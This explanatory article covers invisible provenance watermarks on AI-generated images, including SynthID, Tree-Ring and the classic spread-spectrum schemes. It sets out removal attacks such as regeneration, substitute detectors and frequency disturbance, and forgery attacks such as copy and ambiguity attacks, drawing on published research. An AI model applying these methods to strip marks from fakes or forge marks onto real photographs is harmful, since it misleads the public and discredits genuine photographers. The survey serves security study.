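# Removing and forging watermarks on AI-generated images: can a provenance mark resist both?

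## How invisible image watermarks work and what they are meant to prove

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels through changes too faint for a viewer to notice. A matching program, called the detector, can find it. The technique goes back to the 1990s. Since 2023, companies that run image generators have used it to add a provenance mark to their models' pictures, which is a watermark that indicates where an image came from, usually that a given provider's AI made or edited it. The watermark can survive a screenshot, which removes any label stored in the file's metadata.

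A watermark detector checks an image for one embedded signal, not for whether the image looks artificial. If a generator doesn't embed that signal, the detector won't flag its images, even crude fakes.

In a removal attack, someone spreading a marked fake alters it until the detector no longer finds the mark, while keeping the picture usable. In a forgery attack, also called spoofing, someone causes the detector to find a provider's mark on an image the provider never marked, for instance to make an authentic photograph look AI-generated. A provenance mark is good evidence only to the extent that it withstands both attacks, and whether a single mark can do so depends first on how the detector determines whether an image is marked.

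### From embedding to verdict

The best-documented watermark in wide use is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which other providers have adopted. *SYNTHID-IMAGE* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pair of neural networks: an encoder that takes a finished image and returns a nearly identical one containing the mark, and a decoder that takes any image and returns a score. Because the encoder works on the pixels after generation, SynthID is a post-hoc watermark, and the encoder needs no knowledge of the model that made the image.

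Google trains the two networks together. The decoder sees images with and without the mark and is penalised for errors on either kind. The encoder must keep the perceptual distance *d(x, f(x))* between the original image *x* and the marked image *f(x)* within a set limit, ε. A larger ε would make the mark more robust but easier to see. During training, Google also inserts random edits between the encoder and decoder, such as the crops and compression that images undergo online, which favours marks that remain readable after those edits.

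People have to judge whether a watermark is invisible, because automatic measures of image quality miss obvious flaws, especially small ones. During development, the SynthID team compared original and marked images side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. For SynthID-O, the variant Google offers to outside partners, they also collected 10,000 ratings from outside raters, who looked for visible flaws in single images. Watermarks are harder to hide in images with little texture, such as logos in two flat colours or nearly uniform backgrounds. Gowal and colleagues note that a provider can choose to leave such images unmarked.

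A mark can also carry a message, called its payload. SynthID-O fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. The payload might identify the model or the customer that produced the picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also lists timestamps and policy tags. It strictly separates the payload from the key, the secret that determines the mark and that a detector needs to find it. In a learned system like SynthID, the trained networks seem to serve much of the purpose of a key, which is one reason for Google to keep them private.

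After an image is shared, people may resize it, put text over it or run it through filters. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs under 30 such edits. The detector reports a mark when the decoder's score exceeds a threshold. Gowal's team set this threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked images would be wrongly reported as marked after the same edits at their harshest. At that setting, the detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each edit varied at random and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The hardest category was several edits in combination, for which the detector found 98.06% of the marks at the most severe setting.

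The competing methods were unevenly robust. StegaStamp, an older public system whose marks were the most visible of those tested, lost no detections to added noise, but the detector found only about a quarter of its marks after spatial changes such as crops and rotations. The best competing method overall had a detection rate of 90.62% across all edits at random strength. These figures come from Google's evaluation of its own system, and they cover everyday handling, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

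A SynthID mark showed the same durability outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026, when a picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell, apparently in distress in a hospital bed, spread on Reddit and X. According to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes found the mark even though users had shared the picture as screenshots.

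### Marks written into the starting noise

An in-generation watermark is added while the image is being generated. Most current image generators that use such marks are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. Many of them work on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the image, and convert it to pixels only at the end. The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, represent a 512 by 512 pixel image as a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, about a fiftieth as many numbers as the finished image contains. The random noise at the start is called the initial latent, and much of the image's final composition depends on it.

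Tree-Ring, a method from 2023, puts its mark in the noise from which the generator makes an image. This noise is random except for a ring-shaped pattern in its frequencies, the mixture of coarse and fine waves that make up the noise. The generator then runs as usual, and the method does not alter the pixels afterwards. To check a picture, the detector uses inversion, which means running the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, called the initial latent. It then measures how closely the rings in the estimate match the expected ones. The estimate is never exact, partly because the detector does not know the prompt and partly because someone may have edited the picture.

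Cao and colleagues consider in-generation marks more secure and resilient than post-hoc marks, because they are part of how the image is made rather than added to its surface afterward. Gowal and colleagues chose post-hoc marks mostly for practical reasons. An in-generation mark depends on the particular model, so a company with many models would need many detectors. Inversion also takes a lot of compute, and they expect detectors to run several orders of magnitude more often than encoders, since platforms may want to screen most of what people share.

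Post-hoc watermarking, which adds the mark after the image is generated, has two drawbacks. It always changes the image a little, whereas some in-generation methods provably preserve image quality, though they can make a generator's output less varied. It also produces marked and unmarked versions of the same picture, and an attacker who gets both will find the mark much easier to attack.

Neither paper establishes whether post-hoc or in-generation watermarks are sturdier. Google's benchmark compares SynthID-O only with other post-hoc systems. The survey lists SynthID as an in-generation method, although its developers describe it as post-hoc.

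### Missed marks and false alarms

A detector can miss a watermark or report one in an image that has none. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that the detector reports as marked when nobody is attacking.

A simple 100-bit mark shows how the threshold governs both errors. The detector reads 100 bits from an image and counts how many match the provider's pattern. An unmarked photograph contains no pattern, so each bit is like a coin flip and about 50 will match by chance. In a freshly marked image, all or nearly all of the bits match. The threshold must be set between these two counts.

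| Matching bits required | Chance that an unmarked image passes | False alarms per billion unmarked images | Marked image that keeps 90 bits | Marked image that keeps 70 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | about 3 in 10 million | about 280 | found | missed |
| 65 | about 18 in 10,000 | about 1.8 million | found | found |

A marked image that keeps 90% of its bits passes at either threshold, and 90% is realistic after heavy editing. In the SynthID-O tests, the decoder read 99.59% of payload bits correctly on average across edits of random strength, and 89.46% under the most severe combinations. The stricter threshold detects such images just as well and avoids nearly all the false alarms. The lower threshold helps only with badly damaged images, such as the one in the last column.

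The threshold also determines how many bits an attacker has to change. At a threshold of 75 matching bits, a removal attack must spoil 26 bits of an intact mark, and a forgery attack must gain about 25 matches on a typical photograph. Lowering the threshold to 65 raises the number for removal to 36 and reduces the number for forgery to about 15. The effort needed to change each bit depends on what the attacker knows about the system.

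The odds in the table assume that the 100 bits behave like independent fair coins. Real decoders' bits usually do not, as Gowal and colleagues point out, citing earlier measurements. A decoder may produce 1 more often than 0 in some positions, or several bits may change together because they respond to the same feature of the image. Suppose the bits came in 25 blocks of four, with all four bits in a block always equal. The detector would still count 100 bits, but only 25 of them would be independent, and an unmarked image would reach 75 matches about 7 times in 1,000 instead of 3 times in 10 million. Even weaker dependence between bits can make a published error rate far too optimistic if it was calculated as though the bits were independent fair coins.

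The SynthID team therefore measures the false alarm rate on real images. It runs the decoder on a large set of pictures known to be unmarked and counts how many score at least as high as the picture in question. If *m* of *n* such pictures do, the result is (1 + *m*)/(*n* + 1). This is a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would score at least as high by chance, and it requires no assumption about coins. The reference pictures must resemble the ones that people will submit, and the method needs a great many of them. Since the smallest value the formula can give is 1/(*n* + 1), showing that a picture's score is a one-in-ten-million event takes about ten million unmarked images.

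SynthID also differs from the 100-bit example in that its decoder produces one score for whether a mark is present and separate readings for the payload bits, so the detector can detect a mark without decoding the message. When Gowal and colleagues made SynthID-O detect marks by counting matching payload bits instead, it found just under 99% of them at the most severe settings, compared with 99.72% using the dedicated score. They also describe running a second test against a reference set of marked images and letting the detector abstain when the evidence is inconclusive.

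A low false positive rate offers no assurance against forgery. Gowal and colleagues class removal as an attempt to cause a false negative and forgery as an attempt to cause a false positive, which is correct as a description of the detector's output. But the false positive rate applies to images that people made without considering the detector, while a forger chooses an image and alters it specifically to pass the threshold. The rate of 3 in 10 million is the chance that an ordinary photograph passes by accident, so a court or newspaper cannot use it to assess a photograph that somebody had a motive to tamper with.

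### SynthID in use by December 2026

Google launched SynthID for images in August 2023. By 2025 it was marking all of its own AI-generated imagery and had marked over ten billion images and video frames in total. Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, reported that the company's count had passed 100 billion images and videos in May 2026. By October it was 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). If the last two figures count the same things, Google and its partners added more than half a billion marked items a day between May and October. These totals count the watermarks embedded, an unknown share of which will no longer be readable.

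The largest outside adopter of SynthID is OpenAI, which began adding the marks in May 2026 to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. These images also carry signed metadata under the C2PA industry standard (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). InfoQ (2026) names three more adopters: the South Korean internet company Kakao, the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which planned to use SynthID in its Cosmos model.

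Apple came last, announcing in June that photos adjusted with its AI tools would carry a hidden SynthID mark (Apple, 2026). *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* (Chawake, 2026) reported in October that the update would also mark pictures from Image Playground, Apple's image generator. The marking was active by 8 November, according to WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026). The iPhone has no built-in way to read the mark. Google's public checker, open since 7 October, covered Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao at launch, according to Novak's *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (2026).

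When several companies share one watermarking system, a detector has to tell their marks apart, and Gowal and colleagues use the payload to do this. OpenAI's checker looks only for OpenAI's marks. Its result can include the model and the time of generation when that information is available, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Content provenance*.

### What the mark asserts

The harm from an attack depends on what the watermark is meant to prove, even though the encoder, score and threshold work the same way in every case. All the SynthID marks described above are meant to show that AI made or edited the image. If someone removes the mark from a fake, the watermark detector can no longer distinguish it from the many images that were never marked. Forging the mark on a real photograph casts suspicion on it. Someone incriminated by a genuine photograph could have the mark added,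 then cite the detector's result as evidence that AI made or edited the image.

A mark could also certify that an image is authentic, for instance that a camera captured it and nobody has altered it since. Removing such a mark hurts real photographs by taking away their proof of authenticity, while forging one makes fakes more credible. Cao and colleagues warn of this kind of forgery, in which attackers copy valid marks from legitimate images onto manipulated ones to make misinformation more credible. Their warning holds for marks of authenticity, but a forged "AI-made" mark makes a picture less credible. Papers on forgery do not always make clear which claim a mark is meant to support, so readers have to work that out before they can judge how serious an attack is.

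If a watermark names its source, forging it can also harm that source. Gowal and colleagues describe forgery mainly as a way to attribute a potentially incriminating image to someone who had nothing to do with it. A forged Google watermark on a vile picture would attribute the picture to Google, whether or not AI made it.

The words "made or edited" also cover photographs that are mostly what the camera recorded. Apple, for example, adds the mark after changes such as Spatial Reframing, which shifts a photograph's viewpoint and generates new content only where the shift leaves gaps. The detector's answer is then correct, but a viewer who concludes that the scene never happened is wrong, even though no attacker was involved.

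Apple also supports the opposite claim, that a photo is authentic, by using a digital signature. In September, Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image, a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in which the camera signs its sensor data so that users can prove a photo is authentic. A digital signature is very hard to fake but easy to lose. That suits a claim of authenticity, because photographers who want to be believed will want to keep the signature intact. An "AI-made" mark is different because the person holding the picture often wants it removed.

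## The security model inherited from copyright watermarking

In the 1990s, long before image generators existed, engineers developed watermarks for rights owners, such as photographers and film studios, who wanted to sell digital works and still keep some control over the copies. The patent on one influential method, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, lists its purposes as proving ownership, identifying infringers and carrying a hidden message. The adversary was anyone who had a marked copy and a reason to defeat the mark, often a paying customer who could study the copy for years.

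Blake and Latifi, in *Digital Watermarking Security*, list three things an adversary might want to do without permission: remove a mark, embed one, or detect one. Removal doesn't require recovering the original picture. Unauthorised embedding is now called forgery. Unauthorised detection can also do harm, because a company that charges clients for finding stolen copies would lose its business if anyone could find them.

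The model also assumes that the adversary knows the whole watermarking method and lacks only the key. *Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) takes this assumption from a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs laid down for ciphers in 1883. Nobody can measure how long an algorithm will stay secret, so security should not depend on its secrecy.

### Spread-spectrum marking

In 1997, Cox and colleagues published a method that borrows an idea from military radio, where a sender spreads a weak signal over a wide band so that an enemy struggles to find or jam it. To mark an image, the embedder converts the pixels into coefficients, numbers that give the strength of each coarse or fine pattern in the picture. It selects the coefficients that matter most to the eye, because an attacker can't damage those much without spoiling the picture. The key determines a long, random-looking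 sequence of small values. The embedder adds one value to each selected coefficient and converts the result back into pixels.

The detector recomputes the coefficients *c* and correlates them with the key's sequence *w*:

*C* = (*c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*w*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose there are 10,000 coefficients, the image's own values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10, and every value in the mark is either +1 or −1. In a marked image, the mark adds exactly 1 to each product, and so to the average, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1. The image's own values push the products up and down at random and mostly cancel, leaving noise of 10/√10,000 = 0.1 in the average. The correlation therefore averages 1 for marked images and 0 for unmarked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. A threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations from either average, so the detector misses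 about 3 in 10 million marked images and wrongly flags the same proportion of unmarked ones. Each coefficient has moved by only a tenth of its usual variation, and an observer without the key doesn't know in which direction.

Cox's team made detection easier by first subtracting the original image, which removes most of the noise. This suits an owner in a dispute, who has the original. A blind detector works without the original, so all of the image's variation remains as noise, as in the example.

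### Robustness and security

An edit that wiped the mark from 30% of the coefficients would lower the average correlation to 0.7, well above the threshold. Early researchers competed mostly on surviving such edits, and Cayre and colleagues complain that security got little attention. They use "robustness" to mean a mark's ability to survive processing such as compression, filtering or cropping, and "security" to mean its ability to resist people who set out to remove, read or write the hidden message, above all by learning about the key. Someone who deliberately compresses a picture to remove the mark is still testing its robustness, because the outcome depends only on how much compression the mark can take.

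The terms "robustness" and "security" have since changed meaning. Cao and colleagues use "robustness" to include surviving deliberate removal, and "security" to mean resisting forgery and misuse. A recent paper that calls a mark robust but insecure may therefore mean that it is hard to remove and easy to forge. In 2005, the same phrase would have meant that the mark survives editing but leaks its key, which exposes it to both removal and forgery.

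Cayre and colleagues measure security by the number of marked images an attacker must observe to estimate the key accurately enough. That number depends on whether the attacker has only the marked images, also knows the hidden messages, or also has the unmarked originals. An attacker with the originals doesn't need to remove the watermark from those images, but can use them to learn the key and then use it on other images.

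Their simplest example is a scheme that extracts 512 bits from an image. The key is an ordered list of 64 positions, and the embedder overwrites the bits at those positions with a 64-bit message. If the messages are random, an attacker who sees only marked images learns nothing from any number of them. An attacker who also knows the messages can rule out about half of the wrong positions with each image, and after about nine images can read, erase and write messages. An attacker who has the originals instead of the messages can find nearly all the positions from about six pairs of original and marked images, but not their order. That attacker can remove a message by scrambling it, but cannot read messages or forge them.

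Cayre and colleagues warn that the safe case stops being safe if the message never changes. The bits at the key's positions then never change either, and an attacker can find them from marked images alone. After about 15 images, hardly any other position would have shown the same bit every time. The attacker would then know both the positions and their contents, which is enough to write the same message into a new picture. The scheme's randomness would therefore not protect a provider that hid one constant "AI-made" message in this way.

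### Averaging marked images

Spread-spectrum marks leak even without a constant message, because every marked image contains some evidence about the sequence. In the 10,000-coefficient example, an attacker might run a marked image through a denoising filter to estimate the unmarked original. Subtracting that estimate from the marked image leaves the mark plus the filter's errors. Suppose those errors have a standard deviation of 5, five times the size of the mark, so they hide the mark in any single image. If 100 images share the mark and the errors are independent, averaging the 100 differences cuts the noise to 5/√100 = 0.5, half the size of the mark.

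The attacker can now subtract the estimate from a marked image, which lowers its correlation from about 1 to about 0, or add it to an authentic photograph, which raises the correlation from about 0 to about 1. Blake and Latifi describe both uses of an averaged mark together. Subtraction also does little damage to the image, since it nearly restores the original.

Averaging mainly helps the attacker keep the added mark invisible. Even a single noisy estimate, added at full strength, would raise the correlation by about 1, because the detector averages away the errors, but it would alter the picture about five times as much as the real mark does. The table compares estimates from different numbers of images after scaling each estimate to alter the picture by the same amount, about 1.1 per coefficient.

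| Marked images averaged | Noise left in the full-strength estimate | Share of the mark's signs guessed correctly | Correlation added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 58% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% | 1.00 |

With the threshold at 0.5, ten images are enough for most removal and forgery attempts to succeed. This analysis assumes that the images carry the same mark in the same coefficients. A mark that changed completely from one image to the next would average out along with the noise.

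More generally, the mean squared error of the best estimate is inversely proportional to the number of images. Cayre and colleagues also find that fewer images are needed as the mark's power rises relative to the image's. Doubling the amplitude of a spread-spectrum mark makes it more robust but cuts the number of images needed to a quarter. In experiments described in the journal version, *Watermarking security*, they recovered the secret sequences using standard algorithms for separating mixed signals.

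A more robust mark can also be more secure, even though a detector that tolerates damaged images also tolerates slightly wrong keys. In 2012 Bas and Furon, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, calculated how hard it would be to guess a key that works nearly as well as the real one. They compared two embedding methods at equal levels of distortion, and the key was harder to guess for the method that was more robust to random noise. For both methods, though, finding a working key became far easier once a simulated attacker had a handful of marked examples to learn from, so a long key gave little protection against such an attacker.

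### The copy attack

A forger sometimes needs only one marked image. In *Watermark copy attack*, Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000) copied a mark from one picture to another. They filtered the marked image to estimate the mark, adapted the estimate to the target image, and inserted it there. The attack requires neither the key nor knowledge of the marking algorithm, and they report that it worked very well on both commercial and non-commercial systems. The attacker accepts the poor estimate in the first row of the table and adds it at greater strength, and the adaptation step helps hide the extra distortion.

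A year earlier, Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and Pun (1999), in *Watermark attacks*, had used the same kind of estimate to remove marks. Blake and Latifi point out that a copy attack begins with a removal attack, because the difference between the marked image and the cleaned one is the estimate that the forger needs. This holds only when the removal attack works by estimating the mark. Shifting the picture by a pixel or two can also defeat a detector, because the coefficients no longer line up with the key's sequence, but it gives the attacker no estimate to add to another image.

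*Attack modelling* (Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues, 2001) included both denoising and copying in a single benchmark, and almost all the algorithms tested did poorly. *Evaluation of Security of ML-based Watermarking* (2024) also applied removal and copy attacks, this time to learned watermarks embedded in the internal features of a neural network, and described the security of such methods as brittle.

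### The ambiguity attack

In 1998, Craver, Memon, Yeo and Yeung described a different way to defeat an ownership claim without altering the published picture. An earlier version of their paper, *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships*, warned that without a common standard for watermarking procedures, anyone could claim any marked image.

Suppose Alice takes a photograph *O*, adds her mark *A* and publishes *O* + *A*. Mallory invents a mark *B*, subtracts it from the published picture, and presents the result, *O* + *A* − *B*, as his original. A court then subtracts each alleged original from the published picture. Alice's leaves *A* and Mallory's leaves *B*, so both seem to have proof of ownership.

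The court can try to break the tie by looking for each party's mark in the other's original, since a thief's "original" should still contain the true owner's mark. Mallory's file contains *A*. But when the court subtracts Mallory's file from Alice's, the difference is *B* − *A*, which contains *B*. His mark seems to be in her original too, so the court can't tell whose came first.

Mallory succeeds because the procedure lets each party bring a key and an original. A provider's checker for AI images accepts neither, so this form of the attack does not work against it. Cayre and colleagues left the ambiguity attack and the copy attack out of their theory, regarding them as faults in how designers connect a mark to its meaning. They also noted that under copyright law an author would need to have registered the work with a trusted body anyway.

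### Signatures as a remedy

Craver's team proposed computing the mark from the original with a one-way function, which is easy to run but very hard to reverse. This would stop Mallory from picking a convenient mark and working back to an original that produces it. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith (2003), in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks*, explain that this was not enough, because Mallory can run the function forwards on one invented original after another until the detector finds one of the resulting marks by chance. He would need about 3.3 million attempts on average at a false positive rate of 3 in 10 million, which a computer can make unattended.

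Adelsbach and colleagues therefore made it hard to compute even one valid mark. In the version they recommend, a trusted third party signs the original image together with the owner's identity and the watermarking key, and the mark consists of that identity and the signature. The detector accepts a mark only if it finds the mark in the image and verifies the signature. A mark copied to another photograph fails verification because its signature belongs to the first photograph. They prove this by reduction, showing that any program that could copy marks successfully could also forge the third party's signature on an image the third party had never signed, which cryptographers have good reason to think is infeasible.

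The proof requires the detector to have the unmarked original. For ambiguity attacks, it also requires that the attacker cannot get signatures from the third party. Adelsbach and colleagues concede that this second condition often fails, since a legitimate owner of one picture may attack the owner of another, and could keep requesting signatures until one fitted the disputed image. They suggest one remedy, in which the third party keeps a database and refuses to sign anything that resembles an earlier picture.

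The mark must also be long. Adelsbach and colleagues put adequately secure signatures of the time at several thousand bits, whereas SynthID-O carries 136. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) explain in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* that a larger payload leaves less of the image to carry each part of it, and so less margin for damage. In their tests of one class of learned marks, however, robustness was limited by the kind of damage rather than by payload size as such, so it does not fall by a fixed amount per added bit. Still, a provider that uses most of its payload to prevent forgery has less left for surviving edits. The signature itself does nothing to prevent removal, and Adelsbach and colleagues simply assume that the underlying mark is robust.

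In 2005, Cayre and colleagues considered the copy attack already obsolete for authentication, because designers knew that a mark must depend on the content, as a digital signature does. This is hard to achieve when the detector doesn't have the original image. Blake and Latifi note that such a blind detector would have to recompute the image's signature from a copy that someone may have cropped, compressed or attacked. Current attempts to bind marks to content face the same difficulty.

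### Separate requirements, with one trade-off in the decision rule

These early papers inherited a trade-off between payload, imperceptibility and robustness, which Bistroń and Piotrowski still call the classical one and which does not include forgery. The security literature treats resistance to removal and resistance to forgery as separate requirements, and none of these early papers treats them as opposite ends of one scale. A mark can meet one requirement without the other. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja, in *Digital Image Watermarking*, observed that even a mark nobody can erase does not necessarily establish ownership.

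In *From Weak to Strong Watermarking* (2007), Hopper, Molnar and Wagner formalized this as a contest between a film studio and a hacker. The hacker wins by removing the mark from one of the studio's films, or by making a film that appears marked although the studio never marked it. A scheme has strong security if the hacker can hardly ever do either. They also prove that resistance to removal doesn't guarantee resistance to forgery. From any mark that attackers can't remove, they construct another that is just as hard to remove but that anyone can copy.

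They did find a trade-off in the rule for combining several marks. Suppose a provider puts two marks with independent keys in every image, and the best attack removes or forges either one 10% of the time. If the detector requires both marks, a forger must succeed twice, so the forgery rate falls to about 1%. But a remover needs to destroy only one mark, so the removal rate may rise to 20%. If the detector accepts either mark, the two rates swap. Moving the detection threshold of a single mark involves the same trade-off.

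Hopper and colleagues then avoid the trade-off by alternating the rules. With four marks in two pairs, the detector can accept either mark within a pair but require both pairs to pass. By their formulas, the removal rate falls from 10% to at most about 2%, and the forgery rate from 10% to at most about 4%. Repeating the pattern reduces both rates further if they start low enough. But each extra mark alters the picture a little more, and the formulas hold only if the marks fail independently. If the same edit destroys all four marks, they resist removal no better than a single mark would.

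### What changes for AI provenance

The old model fits AI provenance poorly on its most important quantity, the number of marked images an attacker can observe. A photographer's portfolio might contain a few hundred, while SynthID has marked 180 billion images and videos. Anyone with access to a generator can also generate more and choose what they show. If a provider's marks have a common component, attackers will have plenty of examples to learn it from. How much the marks have in common varies between systems and can't be determined from the number of images.

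A provider also can't easily keep attackers away from the embedder. Adelsbach and colleagues needed a signer that the attacker couldn't query, but an AI photo editor will mark nearly any photograph that a user uploads for a small change. Under the copyright model of a studio against a hacker, a picture that the hacker submits and gets back marked is not a forgery. But for the person in the photograph, or the person who took it, the effect may be much the same as a forgery.

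Public checkers also let anyone detect a watermark, which was once forbidden, so an attacker can test one altered picture after another. The remedy of 2003 needs the authentic image during detection, but when someone has put a false "AI-made" mark on a news photograph, the photographer has that image and the checker doesn't.

In a copyright dispute, a forged or missing mark usually harmed the person who had embedded the real one. This owner had the key, the original and a reason to pay for a better scheme. But a photographer whose authentic picture acquires an AI provider's mark has only the original, not the key, never agreed to the system, and has no say in its detection threshold.

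## How marks are removed from generated images

In the 1990s, an attacker who wanted to remove a mark cleanly first had to learn something about it, for instance by averaging many marked images. Generative models have made that unnecessary. A model trained on millions of ordinary, unmarked pictures can replace an image's fine detail with new detail that seems just as natural but doesn't carry the mark. Other attacks train a stand-in for the detector or disturb the frequencies where a robust mark has to be.

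### Adding noise and redrawing

A regeneration attack adds random noise to the marked image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Diffusion models are trained to do this, so the result looks clean. The model replaces the detail lost to the noise with new detail, which is unlikely to include the watermark.

Noise alone does little to remove a mark. The earlier spread-spectrum example had 10,000 coefficients and a detection threshold of 0.5. Adding noise as strong as the image's own variation would leave the average correlation at 1 and raise its standard deviation only from 0.1 to 0.14, so the detector would still find nearly every mark. Denoising weakens the mark much more. A very simple denoiser would halve every coefficient, because half of the variation it receives is noise. This would halve the mark too, lowering the average correlation to 0.5, and the detector would miss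 about half of the marked images. A diffusion model also uses the way parts of a picture depend on one another, so it can restore more of the scene and keep less of the mark.

The attacker needs only the picture and a publicly available model, and doesn't need the key, access to the detector or knowledge of which watermark is present. A simpler version skips the noise and just compresses the picture into a latent and expands it again, which loses some detail.

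Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2024) ran a well-known early test in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*. They used several methods to mark copies of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, then put the copies through a diffusion model. They measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen marked image higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. After the attack, AUROC fell below 0.65 for several of the marks that alter the picture only slightly.

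AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no provider would use. A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 may miss almost every marked image when its threshold is set to flag only one unmarked image in a thousand, so the figure probably understates the practical loss.

Marks that change the picture more held up better. Tree-Ring, which writes rings into the generator's starting noise, survived well, and StegaStamp fell only to stronger noise. Saberi and colleagues also proved that a detector's combined errors after such an attack cannot fall below a certain limit, which is lower for marks that change the picture more. An attacker can add more noise, but the model then replaces more of the picture with newly generated content.

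### Fooling a substitute detector

Saberi and colleagues attacked Tree-Ring differently, using the fact that small, calculated changes to an input can fool most neural networks. An attacker who has the network's internals can calculate how to change each pixel to lower the detection score. Without them, an attacker can train a substitute classifier to tell marked images from unmarked ones and use it to calculate the changes. The altered images often fool the real detector too.

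This attack lowered Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14 while changing no colour value by more than 1% of its range. The AUROC fell far below 0.5 because the attack overshot, making the attacked image score lower than an ordinary unmarked one in 86% of pairs. A provider who expected this could in principle also treat unusually low scores as suspicious.

The attack's main drawback is the training data it needs, more than the loss of image quality. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner object that the attacker needs unmarked images of the kind the provider's generator makes, while a provider releases only marked ones. They cite a benchmark in which the attack failed without such images, and add that it can't beat StegaStamp without degrading the picture. Saberi and colleagues did break StegaStamp this way, but only with larger changes to the image.

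An attacker may not have to train anything to remove a mark in the starting noise. The detector reads such a mark by inversion, which means running the generator backwards, and anyone with a similar public generator can do roughly the same. The attacker then adjusts the picture until the estimated noise no longer matches. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that a published attack by Müller and colleagues lowered four marks of this type (Gaussian Shading, ROBIN, RingID and Zodiac) to below 0.1 on the same measure. The attack needs only one marked image, but it also requires a public model that resembles the provider's. Such a model is easy to find for the Stable Diffusion family and harder to find for a closed commercial generator.

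### Disturbing the frequencies that carry the mark

Kassis and Hengartner wanted an attack that needs no substitute, training data or diffusion model. They observed that a detector has to look for the same features in every image, whatever the image shows, and asked which features it could use.

Kassis and Hengartner argue that a robust watermark can't rely on individual pixel values, because they differ too much from one picture to the next, or on a single area, because the mark would not survive cropping. An image can also be described as a sum of coarse and fine waves. The alignment of these waves determines where objects sit, so it too varies with the content. The overall strength of each wave, called its spectral amplitude, is much steadier, since nearly all realistic pictures contain a lot of gradual change and progressively less fine change. Kassis and Hengartner conclude that a robust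 mark must sit in these amplitudes. Marks that leave the visible content alone mostly use the fine waves, while Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, which affect the picture's structure, use the coarse ones.

UnMarker disturbs both the fine and the coarse waves. It alters pixels directly to disturb the fine ones, and computes filters that change the picture's smoothness by different amounts in different places to disturb the coarse ones. In both cases, it uses a measure of visible difference to place the changes where people are least likely to notice them. Kassis and Hengartner report that the attack, with some mild cropping added, broke all seven schemes they tested, although the most resistant one was still detected in 43% of images. They call the marks useless at that detection rate. A platform that wants to label every fake would agree, but a 43% chance of exposure might still deter someone who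 has one fake to spread and no way to check whether its mark can still be detected.

Kassis and Hengartner argue by elimination, and later measurements don't fully support their argument. In *MARKNULL*, which introduces a rival attack, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran UnMarker on eight watermarks that carry messages and could still read 92% of the bits on average. They explain that UnMarker works on pixels and so misses marks in the starting noise. But they could also still read 93% of the bits of Stable Signature, which Kassis and Hengartner present as a typical fine-wave mark. Either UnMarker is sensitive to how people set it up, or it removes fewer kinds of mark than Kassis and Hengartner thought. It also takes over 700 seconds per image on a data-centre processor.

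Attacks from 2026 recombine these ideas. Hide&Seek (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) picks out the pixels that most affect an image's frequencies and content, blanks them, and fills them in with a generator trained on unmarked pictures. It leaves the rest of the image untouched, which limits the loss of quality. The attacker must train two modest models, but doesn't need the detector or any knowledge of the watermark.

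Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, add a second watermark over the first. An embedder makes invisible changes that a detector can read, and those changes can damage a mark that is already there. To choose a suitable second watermark, they also trained a classifier to recognise which one an image carries. Together, the two steps cut the share of correctly read bits by between 25% and 48%. Guessing gets half the bits right, so a 48% cut erases the mark almost completely.

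### The argument that no mark can survive

All these attacks beat particular marks, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) consider watermarks in general in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. They prove that no strong watermark exists if the attacker can do two things.

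The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered picture is still as good a response to the original request. The attacker must also be able to make random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, for instance by blanking a small patch and having a model fill it in. A long enough series of these changes must be able to lead from one good picture to almost any other.

The attack is then a random walk. The attacker changes a patch, keeps the change if the picture is still good, undoes it otherwise, and repeats. After enough steps, the picture is close to a random choice from all the good pictures. A detector with a low false positive rate flags very few of those, so the final picture almost certainly passes as unmarked. The argument does not depend on how the mark works, and the attacker needs neither the key nor the detector. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three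 text watermarks and on image watermarks, and removed all of them with minor loss of quality.

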